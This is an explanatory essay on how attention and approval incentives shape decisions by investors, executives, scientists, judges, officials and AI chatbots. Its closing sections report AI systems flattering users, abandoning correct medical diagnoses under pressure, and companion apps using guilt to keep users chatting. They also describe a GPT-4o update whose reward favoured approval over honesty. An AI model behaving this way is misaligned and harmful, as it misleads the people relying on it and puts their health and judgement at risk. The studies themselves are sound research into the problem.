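Rankings of successful investors look like a better guide because they reward results instead of popularity. On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, users can see how others have done and automatically copy their trades. In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) tested how this affects risk-taking among 176 students in Heidelberg.

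Participants chose one of four artificial assets and decided when to sell it. The safest kept its value. The riskiest had a 4% chance in each period of crashing to half its starting price, and otherwise was equally likely to gain 10% or lose 3%. Anyone who held it for all 40 periods had about an 80% chance of a crash.

Before everyone chose again in a second round, some participants saw a ranking of 80 earlier participants by their first-round profits. Others saw the ranking and could also press a button to copy the second-round decisions of one person on it, without knowing what those decisions would be. The researchers classified copiers by the asset the copied person had held in the first round.

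| Before the second round | Participants | Chose the riskiest asset |
|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 80 | 32.5% |
| Ranking | 48 | 47.9% |
| Ranking and copy button | 48 | 65% |

Only 12 of the 80 people in the ranking had held the riskiest asset in the first round, but the top earner was one of them. Of the 17 participants who copied somebody, 12 copied that person. The people at the top of a ranking by profit are those who took large risks and got lucky, as expected when selection is based on a noisy score. Participants who had chosen cautiously between lotteries earlier were the most likely to copy.

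The ranking had a statistically significant effect on choices. The extra effect of the copy button is less certain, since a rough test of the difference between 47.9% and 65% gives a P value of about 0.1.

The copiers were lucky that the top earner switched to a safer asset in the second round and did well, and participants with the copy button ended up with the highest average earnings. Apesteguia and colleagues rightly do not count this luck in favour of copying, but it is hard to say how much risk was too much. Even in the first round, without a ranking, 41% of participants chose an asset riskier than their lottery choice implied. In the 2018 version, they conclude that copy trading reduces welfare and leads to excessive risk-taking, but they kept only the claim about risk in the abstract of the version published in 2020.

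The experiment randomly assigned the ranking, so it shows how the ranking affects the people who see it. It cannot show whether leaders change their behavior when others copy them, because these leaders did not know that anyone would. Apesteguia and colleagues cite some evidence from a real platform, eToro, where Pelster and Hoffmann (2018) found that traders became more prone to the *disposition effect* when others copied them for the first time. The disposition effect is the habit of selling winning investments too early and holding on to losing ones. It can make a trader look good, because some platforms rank people by the percentage of their trades that made a profit, and a loss may not count until the trader sells.

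One trader's mistakes can reach many people through copy trading. On eToro, the top 5% of copied traders had 92.8% of the copiers. The platform pays popular traders up to 2% a year of the money invested in copying them, so they have a direct reason to care how their record looks.

### Chief executives after an award

Business awards bring a chief executive sudden attention, so researchers can look for adaptation by comparing the years before and after an award. But firms often win after an exceptionally good and partly lucky year, so their results would tend to fall back even if the award had no effect.

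Malmendier and Tate (2009), in *Superstar CEOs*, dealt with this by comparing award-winning chief executives with others who could just as well have won. They summarize the method in *Superstar CEOs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009). They estimated how characteristics of firms and chief executives predict awards, matched each winner with the non-winner who had the closest predicted probability of winning at the time, and checked that the two groups looked alike. If the matching worked, both groups had been equally lucky, and their results should have fallen back equally.

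An earlier version of the paper reports that shares in the award winners' firms underperformed both the market and the matched group of "hypothetical award winners", by more than a return to normal would explain. One draft put the gap with the matched group at 12% to 20%.

The winners' pay also rose, both in absolute terms and relative to that of other top executives at the same firm. They spent more time on other companies' boards and on projects such as writing books. Their firms did more *earnings management*, using accounting choices to make reported profits look better without improving the business. An executive with a reputation to protect has an obvious reason to do this.

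These effects were strongest in firms with weak governance, where boards and shareholders have less control over the chief executive. Such firms were no more likely to win awards. This pattern supports adaptation over a rival explanation, that investors overvalued winners' shares and the price later corrected, because it is not clear why weak governance would matter in that case.

The study is the strongest evidence for adaptation among these track records, but it relies on matching people by observable characteristics. Journalists may choose winners partly for charm or a dramatic story, and an executive with those qualities might have taken on outside projects without the award. The comparison also does not separate the effects of attention from those of higher pay or greater power within the firm, which may also follow an award. *Award winning CEOs* (2018) cites other research linking media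 awards to share returns and operating performance, but no experiment has assigned such awards at random.

A chief executive's decisions, unlike an online share tip, can cause thousands of people to lose their jobs or savings. These stakes did not prevent the decline, but the governance results suggest that close supervision reduced it.

### Citations of findings that fail to replicate

Scientists compete for attention too, and citations are one measure of it. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared citations of published findings with the results of 80 attempts to replicate them. Times Higher Education reports that papers that failed to replicate received, on average, 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. Among papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year. The difference continued after the failures became public.

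According to UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*, later authors mostly cited the unreliable papers as if their results were true, though a failed replication could also attract critical citations. The university also says that replicable papers are cited "153 times less", which makes sense only as a difference of 153 citations.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards to more interesting results. Experts can predict fairly well which findings will replicate, so reviewers may notice that a result is weak and accept the paper anyway, which would be selection. Adaptation could work only over a career, if researchers learn from earlier successes to look for surprising results, because a paper's later citations cannot have changed the experiment it reports. The study does not test whether researchers learn this way.

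The researcher Carol Ting objects to how the study classified findings. Her comments appear in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog that shares the paper's title. The analysis seems to treat an original finding as false if its replication was not statistically significant, although the team behind the largest set of replications had warned against reading its results that way. If replications have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they will miss one real effect in five.

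Ting's objection weakens the claim that false findings get more citations, but it does not explain the gap. Random misclassification would hide a difference between the two groups by making them look more alike. Misclassification could create a gap only if much-cited findings were harder to repeat for some reason other than being false, such as concerning subtle effects that depend on the setting.

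The figures for *Nature* and *Science* have a more basic weakness, because they compare only 8 papers that failed to replicate with 13 that succeeded. An average gap of about 40 citations a year adds up to about 320 a year across the eight papers, and a single famous paper could account for all of them. The findings also come mostly from experiments in psychology and economics. In medicine, one exciting paper should have less influence, because regulators usually demand several trials before approving a drug. But in the first weeks of an epidemic, a health adviser may have only a few new studies to go on, and the most cited one may have drawn attention because its result was surprising.

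## Media attention and the decisions of public officials

Ambassadors can decide which disasters get emergency aid, and jurors and judges decide how long people spend in prison. The effect of press coverage on these decisions is hard to measure because the worst disasters and crimes attract both reporters and a strong official response. Researchers therefore look for *natural experiments*, in which something unrelated to the case, such as a sports event, changes the coverage.

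### Disaster relief during the Olympics

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US aid. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a storm of similar size had killed 250 people in India. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released US aid.

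Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, looked for the same pattern in about 5,000 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first US agency to respond, provided relief for about one in five, and the networks' evening news covered about one in ten.

The researchers measured competition for airtime in two ways. The first was whether the Olympic Games took place just after the disaster. The second, "news pressure", was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the following 40 days. When a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, these stories took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme. The Olympics do not affect the severity of foreign disasters, so disasters during the Games should need as much help as others. Eisensee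 and Strömberg found that neither measure was related to how many people a disaster killed or affected, after adjusting for season, year, country and type of disaster.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure reduced the probability of coverage by 4 points and the probability of relief by 3 points.

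Eisensee and Strömberg also express the effect in deaths. In their data, a tenfold increase in deaths raises the probability of relief by about 10 percentage points. A disaster during the Olympics must therefore kill about three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief. That chance is about 8 points lower at the highest news pressure in the data than at the lowest, and offsetting this difference takes about six times as many deaths. These ratios are large partly because the death toll had so little influence on relief.

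Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives an estimate of how much coverage affects relief. For disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, coverage raises the probability of relief by about 70 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 percentage points, because a catastrophe such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake gets relief even without coverage, and many small disasters get none even with it.

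The Olympics alone give an estimate of 110 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate may be this high by chance, since only 448 of the disasters happened close to an Olympics. The Games might also reduce relief in other ways, such as by pushing disasters out of newspapers or distracting officials. Distraction by political disputes over the Games is unlikely to be the main reason, because the link between the Games and relief was just as strong without the four most political summer Games.

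The United States treated similar disasters differently for reasons unrelated to need. That is a fault whether the right choice was to give aid or to withhold it, and the study does not show which was right. Coverage of the 1999 storm would have improved the decision if its victims should have had aid, but coverage of the earlier storm led the government to waste money if those victims could have coped without help.

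There is better evidence that coverage directs relief by the wrong criteria. Relief can help only survivors, yet the networks responded mostly to deaths. A tenfold increase in the number of people injured, made homeless or otherwise affected raised the probability of relief by about 10 percentage points, but the probability of coverage by only 3. The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters and less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage has to kill 38,920 people to get as much coverage as a volcano that kills one.

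News coverage of disasters is still uneven. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that foreign earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received more coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. They did not measure the aid that followed.

It is also unclear whether officials were seeking publicity. They may have been, since relief usually brings politicians favourable coverage. But an ambassador could have taken a news report as a sign that Americans cared about a disaster, or viewers could have pressed their representatives to help.

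### French juries and the evening news

Jurors have less to gain from publicity than politicians do. In the French courts that try the most serious crimes, nine randomly chosen citizens and three judges decided guilt and any sentence on the same day. (France has since reduced the number of jurors.) Courts set trial dates months in advance, so chance determines whether television reports an unrelated crime the evening before a verdict.

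Philippe and Ouss (2017), in *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, compared court sentences from 2004 to 2010 with the previous evening's news on the two main channels. Sentences were 86 days longer on average if the news had included at least one crime story, which is 2.4% of the average sentence of about ten years. Because the courts studied usually sentence people to whole years, the increase amounts to an extra year for about one defendant in four.

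News that aired the evening after the verdict, too late to influence it, made no significant difference to sentence length. Local crime rates did not explain the effect, and stories about unemployment or natural disasters did not lengthen sentences. Each story about a miscarriage of justice shortened sentences by about 40 days, although most of these stories concerned a single scandal. IPP's *The impact of the media on court rulings*, a summary from a French research institute, adds that the effect was stronger when more people were watching the news.

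Crime news had no clear effect on whether juries convicted. Philippe and Ouss suggest that such news may change how serious a crime seems without changing how strong the evidence looks.

Nobody knows the right sentence in each of these cases, but the previous evening's news contains no information about the defendant, so it can't help a jury work out who deserves a longer sentence. At best, it could offset a general tendency to be too lenient. About 45% of verdicts followed a crime story, so the news lengthened the average sentence by roughly 39 days (0.45 × 86). But the extra time went only to defendants whose verdicts happened to follow such a story, and even someone who wanted longer sentences probably wouldn't want them assigned by chance.

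Professional judges may be less susceptible to crime news than jurors. Philippe and Ouss found no effect in courts where judges decided without jurors, but most of those courts heard less serious cases. A closer comparison is between defendants accused of serious crimes, who faced jurors only if they were at least 16 at the time of the crime. Crime news lengthened sentences only for the older defendants, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

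The jurors gained nothing by being harsh, so they were not responding to an engagement incentive. The news probably made them think more about crime for a short time, since only the previous day's stories had an effect. An engagement incentive could still lengthen some sentences indirectly, if broadcasters report more crime because crime stories attract viewers.

### Judges who face voters

Many American state judges have a reason to care about publicity because they must win elections. Lim, Snyder and Strömberg (2015), in *The Judge, the Politician, and the Press*, analysed about 1.5 million criminal sentences from 1986 to 2006. To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the crimes, they used the fact that newspapers write more about judges whose courts serve their readers.

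The American Economic Association's *How do politicians respond to media scrutiny?* (2015) uses an example from Florida to show how newspaper markets affect coverage of judges. About 76% of the Florida Times-Union's readers live in the judicial district that includes Jacksonville, so the paper has good reason to cover judges there. The Orlando Sentinel sells most of its copies outside Orlando's judicial district, so judges in Orlando get less scrutiny. Lim and colleagues call the fit between newspaper markets and districts *congruence*. It was unrelated to voters' politics or the kinds of crime in a district, so differences in sentencing between districts with high and low congruence are probably due to newspaper coverage.

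Among judges elected without party labels, eight more articles per judge per year lengthened sentences for violent crimes by 3.4%, or about 5.7 months, according to a study summarized in *A careerist judge with two concerns* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2016). An earlier draft of that study, *Measuring Media Influence on U.S. State Courts* (2010), reports an average of about nine articles per judge per year, so eight more would nearly double the average.

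Coverage had no detectable effect on appointed judges or on those elected under a party label. Lim and colleagues suggest that voters have less reason to rely on the news when the ballot lists each candidate's party, and that a few articles can decide an election when it doesn't. Appointed judges also read newspapers, so this pattern suggests that the judges who did respond to coverage were responding to the prospect of losing an election and not just to crime news. However, states did not choose their selection methods at random, so other differences between states could contribute to the pattern.

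Voters may want harsher sentences. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez cite a 2006 survey in which 48% of Americans thought sentences in their state were too lenient and 8% thought they were too harsh. People who think judges should follow public opinion could see the longer sentences as an improvement, but those who think sentences should depend only on the law and the crime would object that a prison term can be months longer because of where a newspaper is sold.

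Voters also see some mistakes more easily than others. Huber and Gordon (2004) argue in *Accountability and Coercion* that one publicised case can be decisive because voters know little about judges. They also argue that voters are more likely to notice a sentence that is too light than one that is too heavy. The news will cover a murder by a robber who was released after a short sentence, but few people will hear about a robber who spends two unnecessary years in prison.

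Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez show with a mathematical model that media coverage can lead judges to give worse sentences even if the public learns from it which sentence was right. The judge in the model wants to seem competent and not soft on crime. Wrongly giving a light sentence may make her look both incompetent and soft, while wrongly giving a heavy one makes her look only incompetent. When the case is difficult and the public suspects a moderate share of judges of being soft, coverage can lead her to ignore her own reading of the evidence and choose the heavier sentence. If she cares only about seeming competent, coverage never makes her decisions less accurate in the model.

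Coverage may also make courts more consistent. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez cite another study by Lim, which found that damages awarded in conservative and liberal districts differed less where the press covered the courts more.

### Press coverage as oversight

The argument for giving officials more attention is that voters can't reward or punish what they never hear about. Representatives whom nobody watches can neglect their district, or side with their party against the district's wishes, and still expect to keep their seats. On this view, rewarding attention is a crude form of oversight, and removing the reward may leave officials with no reason to do their jobs well.

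Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, tested this argument on the US House of Representatives, using the congruence method that the study of judges later borrowed. In one part of north-western Missouri, for example, people mostly read the St. Joseph News-Press, which had 93% of its readers in their congressional district. Further south in the same district, people read The Kansas City Star, which had only 18% of its readers in the district and therefore less reason to cover their representative.

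Voters in areas with high congruence knew more about their representative, but not about their senators or which party controlled the House, so they were probably not just more interested in politics.

Representatives also behaved differently. Compared with a district where local papers had almost no readers, one whose papers had all their readers there could expect its representative to:

- testify at 46% more congressional hearings, or about 1.5 more in each two-year Congress
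- vote less strictly with their party, so that the gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 25% smaller
- bring in about 10% more federal spending per person

Districts rarely differ by the full range of congruence, which runs from 0 to 1. The standard deviation across districts is 0.24, so typical differences would be about a quarter as large.

Snyder and Strömberg acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for representatives than for voters, because they could not compare different parts of one district. Representatives did testify more often when new boundaries improved a district's congruence. In that comparison, the effect on spending fell to between 3% and 5% and was only marginally significant, perhaps because Congress had approved much of the money years earlier.

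Representatives who do more for their districts do not necessarily make better decisions for the country. If a district gets more federal money because its newspaper covers its representative well, other districts may get less, even if the money builds a worthwhile harbour. Representatives who vote less often with their party may be following local opinion, but Snyder and Strömberg measured how far apart the parties voted, not whether votes matched what constituents wanted.

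One of their examples is Jack Brooks, a Texas representative whom local papers covered closely. He testified 14 times in 1994, at least once to request money for public works in his district, which had six major ports. He lost his seat that year, partly because he had supported a crime bill that banned assault weapons. The coverage helped voters remove a representative who had voted against their wishes, which fits the oversight argument but doesn't show whether the ban was good policy.

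Research on state legislatures has reached similar conclusions. Myers (2025) also used the overlap between newspaper markets and districts in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*. According to PoliSciData's *Stronger Local News Makes State Legislators More Moderate, Accountable, and Productive*, legislators with more coverage did more work for their constituents, took positions closer to those of the typical voter, and had a larger advantage at the next election. Auslen found in *Statehouse Democracy without the Electoral Connection* that state policy followed public opinion more closely where there was more media coverage, though this is a correlation.

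The effects may differ by medium. Snyder and Strömberg found that a close match between television markets and congressional districts did not help voters name House candidates. Local television covered members of Congress much less than newspapers did. A broadcaster can therefore have a large audience in a district but provide little oversight of the district's representative.

### Rude tweets and congressional hearings

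Likes and shares give politicians faster feedback than elections do. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2023) analysed all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009. Software scored each tweet from 0 to 100 by how likely people were to find it rude or disrespectful (*The Psychologist*). Incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and politicians became less civil after receiving such feedback.

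This resembles Brady and colleagues' finding about outrage among ordinary Twitter users and has the same weakness, because a long political dispute could increase both the likes and the rudeness. Frimer and colleagues attribute only part of the rise in rudeness to feedback.

Likes are also a poor guide to whether voters approve. A co-author quoted in Newswise's *American politicians have become less civil on Twitter over time* thinks uncivil tweets probably get many likes because frequent retweeting exposes them to more readers. Another co-author, Matthew Feinberg, writes for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that incivility may catch people's attention but leaves them less interested in hearing from the politician again. If so, politicians who tweet what gets likes may be harming their careers. The effect on their decisions is less clear, since a tweet's civility does not determine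 its accuracy.

Committee hearings offer politicians another chance to *grandstand*, or use an official occasion to impress an outside audience. A representative could question a witness to find out why a programme failed, or to produce an angry clip for the evening news. Either kind of questioning can attract attention, but only the first helps the committee decide what to do.

Snyder and Strömberg counted how often representatives testified as witnesses at hearings, which is only indirect evidence about grandstanding because testimony can be a performance too. However, representatives with more press coverage also testified more often to the committees that control taxes and spending, and their districts received more money. This suggests that at least some of the testimony was real work. The results do not cover how representatives question other witnesses, which is where grandstanding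 may be most tempting. To measure it there, researchers would have to judge whether the questions brought out useful information or changed a bill.

### Visible actions and invisible results

Whether attention rewards good work or the appearance of it depends partly on what the audience can see. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez cite the economist Andrea Prat, who distinguishes between showing people what an official did and showing them how it turned out. If people see only the action, an official may choose whatever looks good. An official who wants to seem competent has more reason to get the decision right if people also learn the outcome. But a fear of seeming soft can undo this benefit, as it does for the judge in Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's model.

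Voters can see relief arriving after a flood, but when a flood barrier works, there is little damage for them to notice. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied disasters, government spending and elections in the United States. They report, in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021), that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

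The better decision is clearer here than in the sentencing studies. If the estimate is even roughly right, the government should have spent more on preparedness. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the reward drew effort towards the task that people could observe. A health minister who pays for the adviser's extra hospital beds has the same problem.

Healy and Malhotra studied voting, not media coverage, so their results do not show whether more reporting on preparedness would help. It might, if journalists inspected flood barriers and counted hospital beds before a disaster. But stories about unused hospital beds would have to compete for airtime with events such as the Olympics.

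## Chatbots tuned to user approval

Chatbot users can rate each reply as soon as they have read it, whereas voters judge an official every few years. OpenAI's ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for this. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

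### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

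Adding user ratings to the reward can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one, even if the ratings count for less than half of the total. Suppose the main signal gives the honest reply 1 point and the flattering one 0.8, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.82. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply does, at 0.84 to 0.80.

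OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test relied on ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded, and a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups was likely to pass. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

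OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

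OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company calls it an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned thumbs-up ratings as a normal part of training, but in the second it presented the reward signal as new. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. To find out how much the ratings mattered, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them, as Han and colleagues did at Meta with predicted heart reactions.

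### What OpenAI says it optimises for

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people do what they came to do. It also said the company had changed how it used feedback, was trying to measure long-term usefulness, and would have ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions.

OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are still a form of engagement, but they are probably a better proxy for usefulness than viewing time, because a quick and correct answer may bring the user back even though it shortens the session. Flattery may also bring the user back, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in both kinds of visit. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily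 and weekly users and describes advertising as a source of income alongside subscriptions.

### Siding with the user in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, examines, among other questions, whether flattery brings people back. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said visitors should take their rubbish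 home. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The study's best-known figure is that AI models affirm users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be an average of three gaps in percentage points: 51 for the Reddit posts, 48 for general requests for advice and 47 for statements about harmful actions. The Reddit gap is hard to interpret by itself because humans score zero as a result of how the researchers selected the posts. A model that affirmed users at random half the time would have a gap of 50. The general requests make a fairer comparison, because people endorsed the user's action in 39% of them.

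The people in the comparison were also strangers to the user, and a friend might have been kinder. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to a critical letter in Science, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect. They chose strangers because many users see a chatbot as a neutral outsider.

Three experiments then tested what such replies do to people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set it up to be either critical or about as sycophantic as leading commercial models. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to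 7, after the sycophantic version than after the critical one.

| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (human or AI) made a significant difference to these judgements.

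People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called the model "objective" or "fair". A company that trained its chatbot on ratings or return visits would tend to reward the replies that made people more certain and less willing to apologise. The study measured only people's stated intentions straight after one conversation, so "dependence" in its title is a strong word for the result.

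The experiments also cannot show how much of each gap came from flattery and how much from criticism, because one chatbot affirmed and the other disapproved. They included no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. The ratings are evidence about decision quality only when someone knows who was at fault. The Reddit verdict gives a rough answer for the imagined disputes, but in the real ones some participants may have been right, and those among them who heard criticism may have apologised when they had done nothing wrong.

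### Patients who disagree with the diagnosis

Medical questions have firmer answers, and mistakes can do more harm. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write misleading advice about 50 drugs. Each request treated a drug's brand name and generic name as different medicines, as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol would. The models could match such names almost perfectly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 requests. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason.

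Training GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples of refusal also worked. The retrained model rejected all 100 false requests about cancer drugs, but in a separate check it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable ones. These results may reflect obedience more than flattery, because the models were following instructions and nobody had expressed an opinion for them to agree with.

In longer conversations, chatbots often give in when users push back. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a user defends an unsafe belief over five messages, such as that a worrying symptom needs no doctor. Across 20 models, 5.9% of replies to the first message supported the belief. This rose to 58.5% after the second message, in which the user appealed to personal experience, and 75.7% after the fifth, in which the user demanded agreement. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the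 overall rate from about 58% to 44%. The worst results came from conversations about whether to seek care, where giving in could be most dangerous. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) also found that models abandon correct diagnoses under sustained pressure.

A test that asks each question only once would have missed almost all of this. But the 75.7% figure includes many small and older models. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, supporting the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its replies, although it did so at least once in half of its conversations.

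The most recent comparison, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without describing any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it resembled the correct diagnosis. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, the rates were 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two widely used chatbots. When the patient named a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it 2.8% of the time, and Google's older Gemma 3 adopted it 50% of the time.

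GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible wrong belief, mostly to something the patient had not suggested, so counting only adopted beliefs makes it look steadier than it was. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65% of the time when a patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease. The models seem to react more to the objection itself than to what the patient believes. On medical exam questions, both commercial models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy after three rounds of pressure from a patient with a plausible wrong belief. If the public-health adviser told such a model that its estimate of bed shortages seemed too low, it might raise the estimate even though she had given it no reason to.

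Real patients may behave differently from the simulated ones, who used clinical terms that few patients know. The researchers had also turned off the models' extended reasoning. One type of simulated patient reported that other AI systems had reached a different diagnosis, which was arguably evidence as well as pressure and might reasonably make a doctor reconsider.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

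These tests suggest that the newer commercial models resist false beliefs better than many others, but none of the tests compares these models with the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. Companies may also have worked hardest on the problem in medical questions. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation changes people's judgement about relationships.

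Users' own impressions are less favourable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Some users still complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything. One with health anxiety wrote that it supplied illness statistics without question and then offered more, which kept the worry going. Others who felt isolated or had been through trauma sought and valued the affirmation. The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "flattery", so they show what users noticed but not how common it was.

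Even accurate reassurance can be bad for some patients. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* discusses someone who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A therapist would help the patient learn to do without reassurance, but a chatbot may list unlikely scenarios and soothe the patient, which gives them a reason to ask again. The patient might give both replies a thumbs-up.

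### Warmer models make more mistakes

A company may make its chatbot friendlier without meaning to make it agree with users more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether the first change causes the second. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer while keeping the content the same, then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

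The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or conditions.) The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and to 11.9 when the user sounded sad. It stayed at 7.4 when the user mentioned what was at stake.

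The study included the kind of control that El and Zou's experiment on simulated audiences lacked. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself does not explain the errors. The warm models kept their scores on mathematics and, with one exception, on a broad test of knowledge. A developer who checked only those scores might not have noticed the errors.

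This training used no ratings or engagement measures. The models had only imitated a warm style, which suggests that in human writing warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction. Tuning for approval could therefore reduce accuracy indirectly, if users reward friendliness and friendlier models agree with them more. The experiment does not show that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

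### Companions that delay goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two researchers checked whether each reply used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there.

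Such replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. Income from engagement may explain the difference between Flourish and the others, but it does not explain the order of the other five, since Chai carries advertising and had the lowest rate among them. The replies also don't prove that anyone designed them, since a model playing a romantic character could have learned such lines from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay.

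To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion's reply was chosen at random.

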